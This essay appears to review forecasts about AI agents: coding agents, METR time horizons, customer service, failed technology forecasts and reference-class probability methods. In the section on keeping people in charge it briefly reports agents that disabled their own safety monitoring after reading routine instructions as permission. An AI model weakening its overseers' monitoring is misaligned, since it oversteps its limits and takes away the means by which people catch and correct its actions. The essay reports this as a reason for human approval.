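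Automatic checks also help companies train better models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

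Mistakes in code are also easy to reverse. Programmers keep a record of every change, so an agent can work on a copy and a person can discard the result. Nearly everything a programmer handles is text, including code, commands and error messages, so a coding agent doesn't need to navigate drop-down menus.

Agents are especially well suited to rewriting a program in another programming language, because the old version shows what the new one should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model, moved it in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could type. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had reason to publicise the result. The result also may not carry over to designing a new product,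 where there is no old version to compare against. Even so, few companies would have attempted such a rewrite with human programmers.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, as he recalled at a Salesforce event covered by CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025*. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Nobody has a count for all the world's code, but it's hard to believe that AI wrote 90% of it in 2025 when only a fifth of organisations were scaling coding agents in 2026.

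Coding agents have changed how programmers work, but so far they mostly produce software for existing platforms. They may weaken the companies that sell such software. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents. But employees still open an expenses program built in-house in a browser, so this is not yet the move from applications to agents that Gartner expects.

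### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how quickly agents are improving. It works as follows:

1. Skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some very long tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people.
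4. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI model was about an hour, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person, though the model may finish much sooner. Because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, an employer who needs dependable work would have to give it shorter tasks or check the results.

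The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

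In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between roughly 15 and 40 hours. Within two months a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. The new estimate was weak evidence for revising the forecast, since its margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November the longest time horizon was only three hours above the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

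### Customer service and other work that is harder to check

Customer service also looks like a good job for agents, because it involves a lot of text and many similar requests, but there is nothing like a software test for checking replies to customers. If an agent quotes the wrong refund rule, the customer may believe it and leave, and a company that counts every conversation without human help as "resolved" will record a success. It is also harder for an airline to take back a refund its agent has promised than for a programmer to discard a bad edit.

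Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, says the company has replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents, according to Bathgate at the trade site ITPro. This shows that a large company trusts agents with real customers, but not that those customers get equally good answers. Salesforce also sells these agents, so it has an interest in praising them. In October 2025, Gartner said it expected most companies to split the work, with AI handling routine requests and people handling complicated or emotional ones.

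Newport mentions a manager who told the educator Sal Khan that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff at a call centre. That is a claim about capability, though forecasters often treat such claims as forecasts of adoption. The manager still has to find out, preferably before an agent answers, which 20% of calls need a person.

METR has found the same weakness in research work. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two examples, and Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between software and other work may narrow, then, even if other work never gets tests as good as those programmers use.

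### Why companies keep people in charge

A company can let an agent suggest a change, make it after a person approves, or make it without approval. Most of the savings and most of the risks come from the last option.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to allow it within a year. In August, 56% did. Companies rarely change policy that fast, so part of the drop may come from different people answering. The figure also includes companies that only plan to allow such changes, and plans can change in a month.

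*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. Companies such as insurers and banks will want a person to approve changes to their own systems, since this happened even at the company that built the agents.

IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of AI, and EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% had seen governance, risk or compliance delay AI-driven action. Yet 48% said that agents were already acting across workflows, so the delays have not stopped deployment. Cost is a smaller obstacle for now, with about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents saying that running costs had limited their use of AI.

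### Ed Zitron's predictions

The critic Ed Zitron expected AI to fail for more basic reasons. He argued in 2024 that language models had reached their limit because they would not get any better at avoiding false statements. Luu points out that people could have seen at the time that this was wrong. A program could already run a model in a loop until its code passed the tests, which made the model more useful even if it kept making mistakes.

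Zitron's business predictions were no more accurate. He thought Cursor, a coding-tool start-up, had no realistic buyer and implied that it wouldn't sell even for $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. In the 2024 talk where he called Meta a dying company, he also said that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 15% at Google's parent company and by 17% at Microsoft, and it grew faster at both in the first half of 2026.

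Luu's audit has limits beyond its use of ChatGPT to find the predictions. Luu was the only grader, wrote the article after four hours of sleep, plainly finds Zitron exasperating, and expects the article to contain several errors. After publication, Luu corrected the entry for one prediction that was probably about a different OpenAI model. The audit also covers only predictions that have resolved. Predictions without dates are harder to prove wrong, whether they come from sceptics or enthusiasts. Zitron later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time," and Luu noticed that he then made fewer dated predictions.

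The audit matters less for workplace agents than its tone suggests, because most of its examples concern the finances of AI companies or the progress of their models. Zitron was badly wrong about both. The narrower criticisms from Newport and Karpathy, about what agents could do outside programming and how soon, have held up better. Luu adds that even if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, companies would still find uses for existing models. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that agents had failed at work.

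### Grades as of December 2026

| Forecast | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output in 2025 | Coding agents spread, with little effect on most companies' profits | Unscorable |
| Benioff: one billion agents by the end of 2025 | No sign of anything close | Miss |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | No count of all code | Unscorable, probably a miss outside leading AI companies |
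| Zitron: no realistic buyer for Cursor | Sold for $60 billion | Miss |
| Cotra: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | 27 hours in November, on newer tasks | Due this month, close so far |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications include agents by the end of 2026 | No count | Due this month, unscorable |
| Gartner: over 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | No definition of a project | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |
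| Gartner: 15% of daily work decisions made by agents by 2028 | No definition of a decision | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |
| Gartner: a third of user experiences move from applications to agents by 2028 | No agreed way to count | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |
| Gartner: agents are intermediaries in 90% of business purchases by 2028 | No agreed way to count | Not yet due, probably a miss on a strict reading |
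| Karpathy: agents that work like employees take about a decade | Multi-day software tasks, but weaker judgement | Not yet due |

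## What the failed forecasts had in common

Many forecasts about AI agents aren't due until 2027 or later, but companies have to decide now whether to act on them. One way to judge a forecast early is to look for warning signs, features that people can see when they hear it and that are more common among forecasts that fail. The earlier cases suggest seven:

- *Supply counts.* Promoters cite the number of bots, pilots or developers in place of evidence that people keep using the product.
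- *A loose figure.* People repeat a number without its source or its conditions, as marketers did with "half of all searches".
- *Joining.* The first users gain little until rivals, merchants or friends join too.
- *Multiplying errors.* The product has to get several steps right in a row, and one mistake can ruin the result.
- *A faster tool.* People already have a quicker way to do the most common task.
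- *A seller.* Someone promoting the forecast makes money if others believe it.
- *A stretched definition.* The terms are so vague that a wider reading could later rescue the forecast.

### Eight failed forecasts

The table includes a sign if people could see it while the forecast was still current, even if the forecaster wasn't responsible for it. In the blockchain row, for example, the seller is IBM, not the World Economic Forum's respondents.

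| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Form | Signs visible at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Magic, 1994: Telescript services soon include travel and shopping | Wrong at the time | Little business | Missed | Wrong | Supply counts, joining, multiplying errors, seller, stretched definition |
| Gates, 2001: tablets are America's most popular PCs within five years | Partly right | Never close | Missed | Wrong | Faster tool, seller |
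| IDC and Gartner, 2011: Windows Phone ranks second by 2015 | Wrong | About 2.5%, not 20% | Missed | Wrong | Joining |
| Lessin, 2016: bots are more disruptive than mobile apps were | Looks right now | No mass shift | Missed | Wrong | Supply counts, multiplying errors, faster tool, seller |
| OC&C, 2018: $40 billion of US voice shopping by 2022 | Little sign of it | No meaningful revenue at Amazon | Missed | Wrong | Loose figure, faster tool |
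| Forum respondents, 2015: 10% of world GDP on blockchains by 2025 | Partly right | Under 3% | Missed, could be late until 2035 | Mostly coins, not records | Supply counts, joining, faster tool, seller, stretched definition |
| Gartner, 2022: 25% of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026 | Little sign of it | Far below 25% | Missed, could be late until 2030 | Wrong | Supply counts, joining, faster tool, seller, stretched definition |
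| Gartner, 2024: search engine volume falls 25% by 2026 | Wrong | Google's queries grew | Missed, could be late until 2028 | Wrong | Stretched definition |

All eight forecasts got the size and date wrong, though three were at least partly right about direction. Gartner's search forecast failed despite having almost none of the seven signs. Chatbots were quick, worked without anyone else joining, and had millions of regular users. But Google added the same technology to its search engine, so people could get AI answers without leaving Google. None of the seven signs covers an established company copying the newcomer.

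### Testing the signs on successes

A trait shared by failed forecasts is a useful warning sign only if it is rarer among successful ones. Smartphones, the early web and cloud computing (renting storage and computing power over the internet) are good tests because each succeeded despite having promoters with something to sell and some early uses that looked trivial. At CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, people first found it useful for looking up phone numbers.

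| Sign | Failures with it, out of 8 | Smartphones, the web and cloud computing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply counts | 4 | Common, but with evidence of use as well | Keep if nobody can show repeated use |
| Loose figure | 1 | Present for phones and the internet | Drop |
| Joining | 4 | Absent for the first users | Keep |
| Multiplying errors | 2 | No real test | Keep provisionally |
| Faster tool | 5 | Present only for some tasks | Keep |
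| Seller | 5 | Present in all three | Drop |
| Stretched definition | 4 | Present for cloud computing | Drop |

A seller's interest in a forecast is a reason to check its numbers, but not a good reason to expect it to fail, because sellers are sometimes right. When Steve Jobs announced the iPhone in January 2007, he aimed to sell 10 million in 2008, and Apple sold more than 13 million. Netscape promoted the web while selling web software, and Amazon promoted cloud computing while renting out its own servers. Both shifts happened. IDC and Gartner had no phone to sell, yet their forecasts for Windows Phone were badly wrong.

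Inaccurate figures also circulate about technologies that succeed. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been true only briefly, a few years earlier. The story that McKinsey forecast 900,000 mobile subscribers distorts the actual forecast, which was far too low. So an unreliable figure about a technology doesn't show whether people will adopt it.

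Readers can't judge a forecast in advance by a definition that someone widens later. They can notice vague wording in advance, but it didn't distinguish the failures from the successes. In 2008 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the software company Oracle, complained that the industry had redefined cloud computing to include everything it was already doing. Cloud computing succeeded anyway. Vague wording is still a good reason not to rely on a forecast, since nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

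The number of apps or bots on a platform is a better sign of a failed forecast when it is cited without evidence that people keep using or paying for them. Apple advertised how many apps its store had, much as Facebook advertised its bots, but Apple could also show that people kept spending money. In the 2016 argument over whether bots would kill apps, VentureBeat reported that defenders of apps cited Apple's growing payouts to developers. Promoters of bots had no comparable figure. This test can't be used before a product goes on sale, since the iPhone had no evidence of repeated use in January 2007 either.

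Whether a product needed other companies to join separates the failed forecasts from the successful ones more clearly. A company could rent a server from Amazon without any other company changing anything, and a shop could gain customers from its own website even if its rivals had no websites. TradeLens, by contrast, needed Maersk's rivals to join, and The Maritime Executive reported that analysts thought the industry was sceptical of a product partly owned by a competitor. ABI Research concluded that even the biggest companies in an industry can't always push through a new system.

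The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*. He argues that electric cars and reusable rockets had better chances because they built on existing infrastructure and earlier work. Smartphones, the web and cloud computing fit this rule. But Messenger bots also built on existing infrastructure, so doing that can't be enough by itself.

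The bots also had to compete with faster tools, as people could see from the start. In April 2016, Forrester warned that bots had to be faster than what people already used. That month *Conversational UIs* (2016), an essay by someone who worked on WeChat, counted the taps in Microsoft's own demonstration of a pizza-ordering bot. Ordering took more than 73 taps, compared with 16 for ordering from Pizza Hut through WeChat's menus, including six for a payment PIN. The essay attributed WeChat's advantage to removing the slow parts of using an app, such as installing it, logging in and paying, and not to conversation.

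To judge whether a new tool does a common task faster, a forecaster has to choose the right task, which is much easier in hindsight. Ballmer complained in 2007 that the iPhone was a poor email machine because it had no keyboard. He was right about typing, but most buyers wanted a phone that could also play music and open websites. A forecaster who treated email as the common task would have expected the iPhone to fail.

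With only eleven cases, finding a sign that appears only in the failures proves little. A sign that appeared in four of the eleven purely by chance would be absent from all three successes about 21% of the time. With seven such signs, each independent of the others, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one was absent from all three. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because the cases are famous and anyone looking for signs in them already knows how they ended. The main reason to keep a sign is that it has a plausible explanation, such as that people rarely switch to something slower or rarely wait for others to make a product useful.

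### When errors multiply

None of the three successes is a good test of compounding errors, because none did long tasks on its own. Someone who clicked the wrong link on the early web noticed and went back, but an agent may continue for hours after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with 99% accuracy per step is more likely to fail than succeed at a task of 69 or more steps if it must get every step right.

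In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found a similar pattern in METR's early data on AI agents. The results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

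In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the idea that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the risk per minute fell as the task went on, for every model. The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of which tasks agents can do reliably. If an agent's 50% time horizon is 27 hours, a constant risk implies 99% reliability on tasks of about 23 minutes. The typical curve shape that Hamilton found for earlier models implies 99% reliability only on tasks of under two minutes. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

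*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that even the falling risk may be an illusion. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. If half of all tasks are hard, its average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. It therefore gets through 76% of the second hours it reaches and 81% of the third, so the risk appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task. The hourly average improves only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones in the later hours.

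Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models had to complete a series of steps that a computer could check. When the series was twice as long, the models made more mistakes on the same first steps, largely because the instructions contained longer lists. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that an agent tested on short pieces of a job may do those pieces less well in the full job.

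Agents can recover from mistakes, so their errors don't have to multiply, but they aren't good at recovering yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often could not recover after the first one. The sign is therefore more useful when limited to cases where errors multiply and nothing outside the agent catches them. This narrower version is based on coding agents, since software tests catch many of their errors, so their success isn't independent evidence for it.

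### How sceptics went wrong

Most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* names mobile phones and computers as exceptions. It also notes that the success of some technologies surprised even their inventors. The sceptics in the earlier cases made two main mistakes, which mirror those of the enthusiasts.

One common mistake was to treat a product's current faults as permanent. Ballmer did this with the iPhone's price, and AT&T did it with the car phone. The equivalent for AI is assuming that the current error rate will last, as Ed Zitron did in 2024. Small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference to an agent. If its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, the task length at which it becomes more likely to fail than succeed roughly doubles, from 69 steps to 139. A user who gave up on the agent because it failed at 100-step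 tasks might not find out that it now completes most of them.

The opposite assumption, that errors will soon disappear, is just as risky, as the Forum's forecast for driverless cars showed. A forecaster needs evidence of how fast the error rate is falling on the specific task.

The other mistake was to assume that an idea would fail because one product had. David Haskin compared the iPhone with Apple's Newton, and Syd Lawrence concluded from Messenger bots that nobody wanted to talk to a chatbot. Quartz argues that people dismiss new technologies because prototypes look impractical until infrastructure, manufacturing and culture catch up. That is often true, but Quartz's examples are breakthroughs that people wrongly dismissed, and it leaves out the prototypes that people were right to dismiss.

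A more useful question is whether the reason the first product failed still applies. Telescript agents couldn't book a flight unless the airline installed special software, while Meta's Muse can use an ordinary web page. Messenger bots couldn't handle a reply their developers hadn't planned for, but ChatGPT usually can. But headsets still take time to put on and cover the wearer's eyes, so the failure of Horizon Worlds is still a reason to doubt the next virtual world built for them.

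Sceptics who were right often reasoned the same way as those who were wrong. Forrester's analysts and Lawrence both judged bots by the technology available in 2016, but the analysts predicted only that bots wouldn't be the next big thing that year, while Lawrence gave no time limit. A product's current faults are decent evidence of how it will do next year but a poor guide to the next decade.

### Three kinds of AI agent

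Coding agents, other workplace agents and consumer agents give different answers on the four remaining signs.

| Sign | Coding agents | Other workplace agents | Consumer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply without repeated use | No, many programmers use them daily | Often, with many deployments but little broad use | Partly, since some buyers return but use is very new |
| First users need others to join | No | Mostly no, except for dealings between companies | Less than before, but shops can block agents |
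| A faster tool for the common task | Only for small edits | Depends on the task and the time spent checking | Yes for simple reorders, less so for long comparisons |
| Errors multiply and nothing catches them | Partly, since tests catch many | Yes for much of the work | Yes, unless the customer checks |

The evidence of repeated use is strongest for coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use them throughout the day, often several at once, and that the researchers' use is growing faster than other teams'. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has an interest in reporting heavy use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the computing cost of some researchers' agents at up to $23,000 a day. A company is unlikely to spend that much on agents that don't help, even if it has its own models.

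The same article reports uneven results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model). The 46% success rate on the research tasks suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found on its own tasks.

The gap is larger when the required success rate is higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, time horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Naam blames benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. The exact ratios are doubtful, partly because Naam inferred the METR figures from a different index of AI ability and partly because some of the real tasks may have been impossible.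 But both comparisons suggest that forecasters shouldn't treat METR's time horizons as the length of job an employer can delegate to an AI agent.

This matters even more for other workplace agents, which usually have no equivalent of software tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information, which describes much office work. Models have improved greatly since then, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

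The supply sign is also clearest in this group. Genpact's survey found far fewer organisations using agents broadly than running them in production, so counting deployments doesn't measure habits. The need for others to join is less of a problem, because a company can use an agent to sort its own invoices without asking anyone. It is a problem for Gartner's forecast that agents will be intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses, since a buyer's agent may need to work with thousands of suppliers' systems.

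Consumer agents still need shops to give them access, and disputes over access are not new. In 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *EBay's Bot Block Is a Threat to Web Growth and Hurts Consumers* described eBay's fight with companies whose software searched many auction sites at once, including AuctionWatch, which covered about 300. Shoppers could have found the cheapest Beanie Baby in one search, but eBay had little reason to help rivals' listings appear beside its own. In 2000 a court ordered another of these companies, Bidder's Edge, to stop its automated searches of eBay.

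Amazon has a similar reason to block Muse. Without access to America's largest online retailer, even an agent that makes no mistakes can't compare all the main offers, so the customer may have to open Amazon anyway. A customer who only wants a quick reorder will probably then buy there.

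## How to set probabilities for AI agent forecasts

Warning signs are reasons to raise or lower a probability, but a reader still needs a number to start from. In reference class forecasting, that number is how often similar forecasts came true. The forecaster then adjusts it for what is different about the new forecast.

### The outside view

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The paper distinguishes information about a particular case from information about similar cases. For example, a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel knows something about its author, style and plot, and may also know how well novels of that type usually sell. People rely mostly on what they know about the particular case, even when they know little, and neglect the record of similar cases.

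Suppose an editor likes a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 others. The editor will tend to predict sales in the top 5%, although sales are hard to predict from a manuscript. Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves the prediction back towards the average:

estimate = class average + *r* × (first guess − class average).

Here *r* measures how well such guesses have predicted sales in the past, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose similar novels sell 5,000 copies on average, the editor guesses 45,000, and *r* is 0.2. The estimate is then 13,000.

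*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how Kahneman once made the same mistake. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the expert couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but hadn't used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

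Flyvbjerg applied the method to large construction projects. Rail projects had cost about 45% more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers. A planner using the method finds a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their results and places the new project within it. For forecasts about AI agents, the method needs four steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past forecasts.
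2. Take the share that came true as the base rate.
3. Adjust it for evidence about the new forecast.
4. State a probability and a resolution rule, which says who will measure what, and when.

Flyvbjerg concedes that reference class forecasting can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues also note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity. Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being predicted as a partial solution. Two new products may have nothing in common, but a planner can still compare the percentages by which they went over budget. Similarly, forecasts about phones and blockchains can fail in the same way even though the technologies are very different.

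### From a base rate to a probability

Adjusting a forecast for new evidence is easiest with odds. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, or one chance of being right for every three of being wrong. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the forecast were right than if it were wrong, and multiplies the odds by that number.

- If the evidence is three times likelier when the forecast is true, odds of 1 to 3 become 3 to 3, or 50%.
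- If it is half as likely, they become 0.5 to 3, or about 14%.

A forecaster who starts from a different reference class can draw very different probabilities from the same evidence. One alternative is forecasts about AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 of them (48%) as hits. Another is forecasts about computing and communications technologies, which have a hit rate of about 80%.

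| Reference class | Base rate | Evidence three times likelier if true | Evidence half as likely if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated share of people or spending moves to a technology by a date (top of the range) | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| State of AI Report's predictions for the next year | 48% | 73% | 31% |
| A computing or communications technology exists by a distant date | 80% | 92% | 67% |

Moving from the 25% class to the 80% class multiplies the odds by 12. Evidence about a single forecast rarely justifies a factor that large, so a forecaster who picks the wrong class is unlikely to correct the mistake later.

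The 80% rate comes from forecasts that a technology would exist, so it doesn't suit most forecasts about agents, which already exist. The State of AI Report covers a closer subject, but many of its predictions are about research results and company deals, such as whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Its predictions also look one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three, and its publishers grade their own predictions.

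### 15% of work decisions by 2028

Gartner's prediction that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 is an adoption forecast, a class with a base rate of 5–25%. The midpoint is a probability of 15%, or odds of 3 to 17.

Coding agents can complete tasks that would take a person days, and about a fifth of organisations are putting them into wide use, which favours the forecast. If this would have happened by now in 60% of the cases where the forecast comes true and 20% of those where it fails, it multiplies the odds by 3. Against the forecast, only 17% of organisations in Gartner's own 2026 survey had deployed agents. A share that low might be half as likely if agents were less than three years from making 15% of all decisions, which would halve the odds. Together the two factors raise the odds from 3:17 to 4.5:17, a probability of about 21%.

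Both factors are guesses, but writing them down lets a critic dispute one without rejecting the whole estimate. The factors also have to come from separate evidence. METR's time horizons, high scores on programming tests and the popularity of coding agents all partly reflect the same improvement in models, so giving each a factor of 3 would count that improvement three times.

Gartner's forecast was considerably bolder than one from a panel of AI experts. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the panel expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. Gartner expected AI to make decisions alone, which is much harder than assisting with an hour's work, and to do so two years earlier.

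As worded, though, it can't be scored, because Gartner didn't define a decision. Here is a version that somebody could score:

> By December 31, 2028, AI agents will make at least 15% of four kinds of routine decision at US companies with more than 500 employees: whether to give a customer a refund, pay an expense claim, approve a purchase under $1,000, and grant an employee access to software. An agent makes a decision if it uses a language model and its answer takes effect before a person reviews it. A survey firm chosen in advance will ask 400 randomly selected companies for their November 2028 records and average the four shares. If fewer than 200 companies answer, the forecast is void.

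The new version is narrower and covers decisions that companies can hand over fairly easily. If that doubles the odds, the probability rises from 21% to about 35%. The original wording would let Gartner choose among these two forecasts and many others after seeing the results.

Even professional forecasters can get the wording wrong. Aigazine reports that the expert panel gave "23% odds" to rapid AI progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) points out that the survey actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid progress", should have answered 23%.

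Gartner forecasts that a third of user experiences will move to agents and that agents will be intermediaries in 90% of business purchases. Both forecasts need similar rewriting, as does McKinsey's estimate of the retail revenue that agents will "orchestrate". Morgan Stanley's forecast that agents will account for 10–20% of US online spending by 2030 is closer to usable, but it still needs a named data source for that share and a rule for whether to count purchases that a customer approves at the last moment.

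### 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027

Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 is easy to put in the wrong class. It concerns how many projects will end, not how many people will use agents, so it fits neither the 5–25% range for adoption forecasts nor the 75–95% range for sceptics who predict that a technology will fall short. A forecaster might choose the first range because Gartner predicts a percentage by a date, or the second because the forecast is pessimistic.

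Past projects make a better reference class. The Standish Group, a research firm, reported in 1994 that companies cancelled 31% of software projects before finishing them. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial AI projects before they reached regular use. Gartner's 40% lies between these figures, so even odds are a reasonable starting point for its forecast. The survey in which 71% of respondents said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production adds some support. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 to reflect this gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

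That probability also needs a resolution rule. Gartner made the forecast in June 2025, so the count should include only projects that had their own budget then. A project should count as cancelled if it has neither a budget nor users at the end of 2027. If later projects also counted, companies could cancel every project from 2025 and still report a low cancellation rate because they had started so many new ones in 2027.

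### Have AI forecasts become too cautious?

Most of the forecasts behind these base rates were made before language models became useful, and forecasters have often underestimated AI since then. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

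The institute now runs a larger expert panel, which produced the forecast of work hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts expected much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

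The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development, made the largest recent change. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable items was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's forecasts.

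Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

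These results are good reasons not to use old base rates to forecast what AI will be able to do, but they are weaker evidence about how many companies will use it. In the institute's tournament, forecasters who underestimated AI test scores also overestimated green technology. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Capturing more carbon dioxide required companies to build and pay for equipment, whereas a higher test score required only a better model.

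The tournament also supports relying on past data over personal judgement. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

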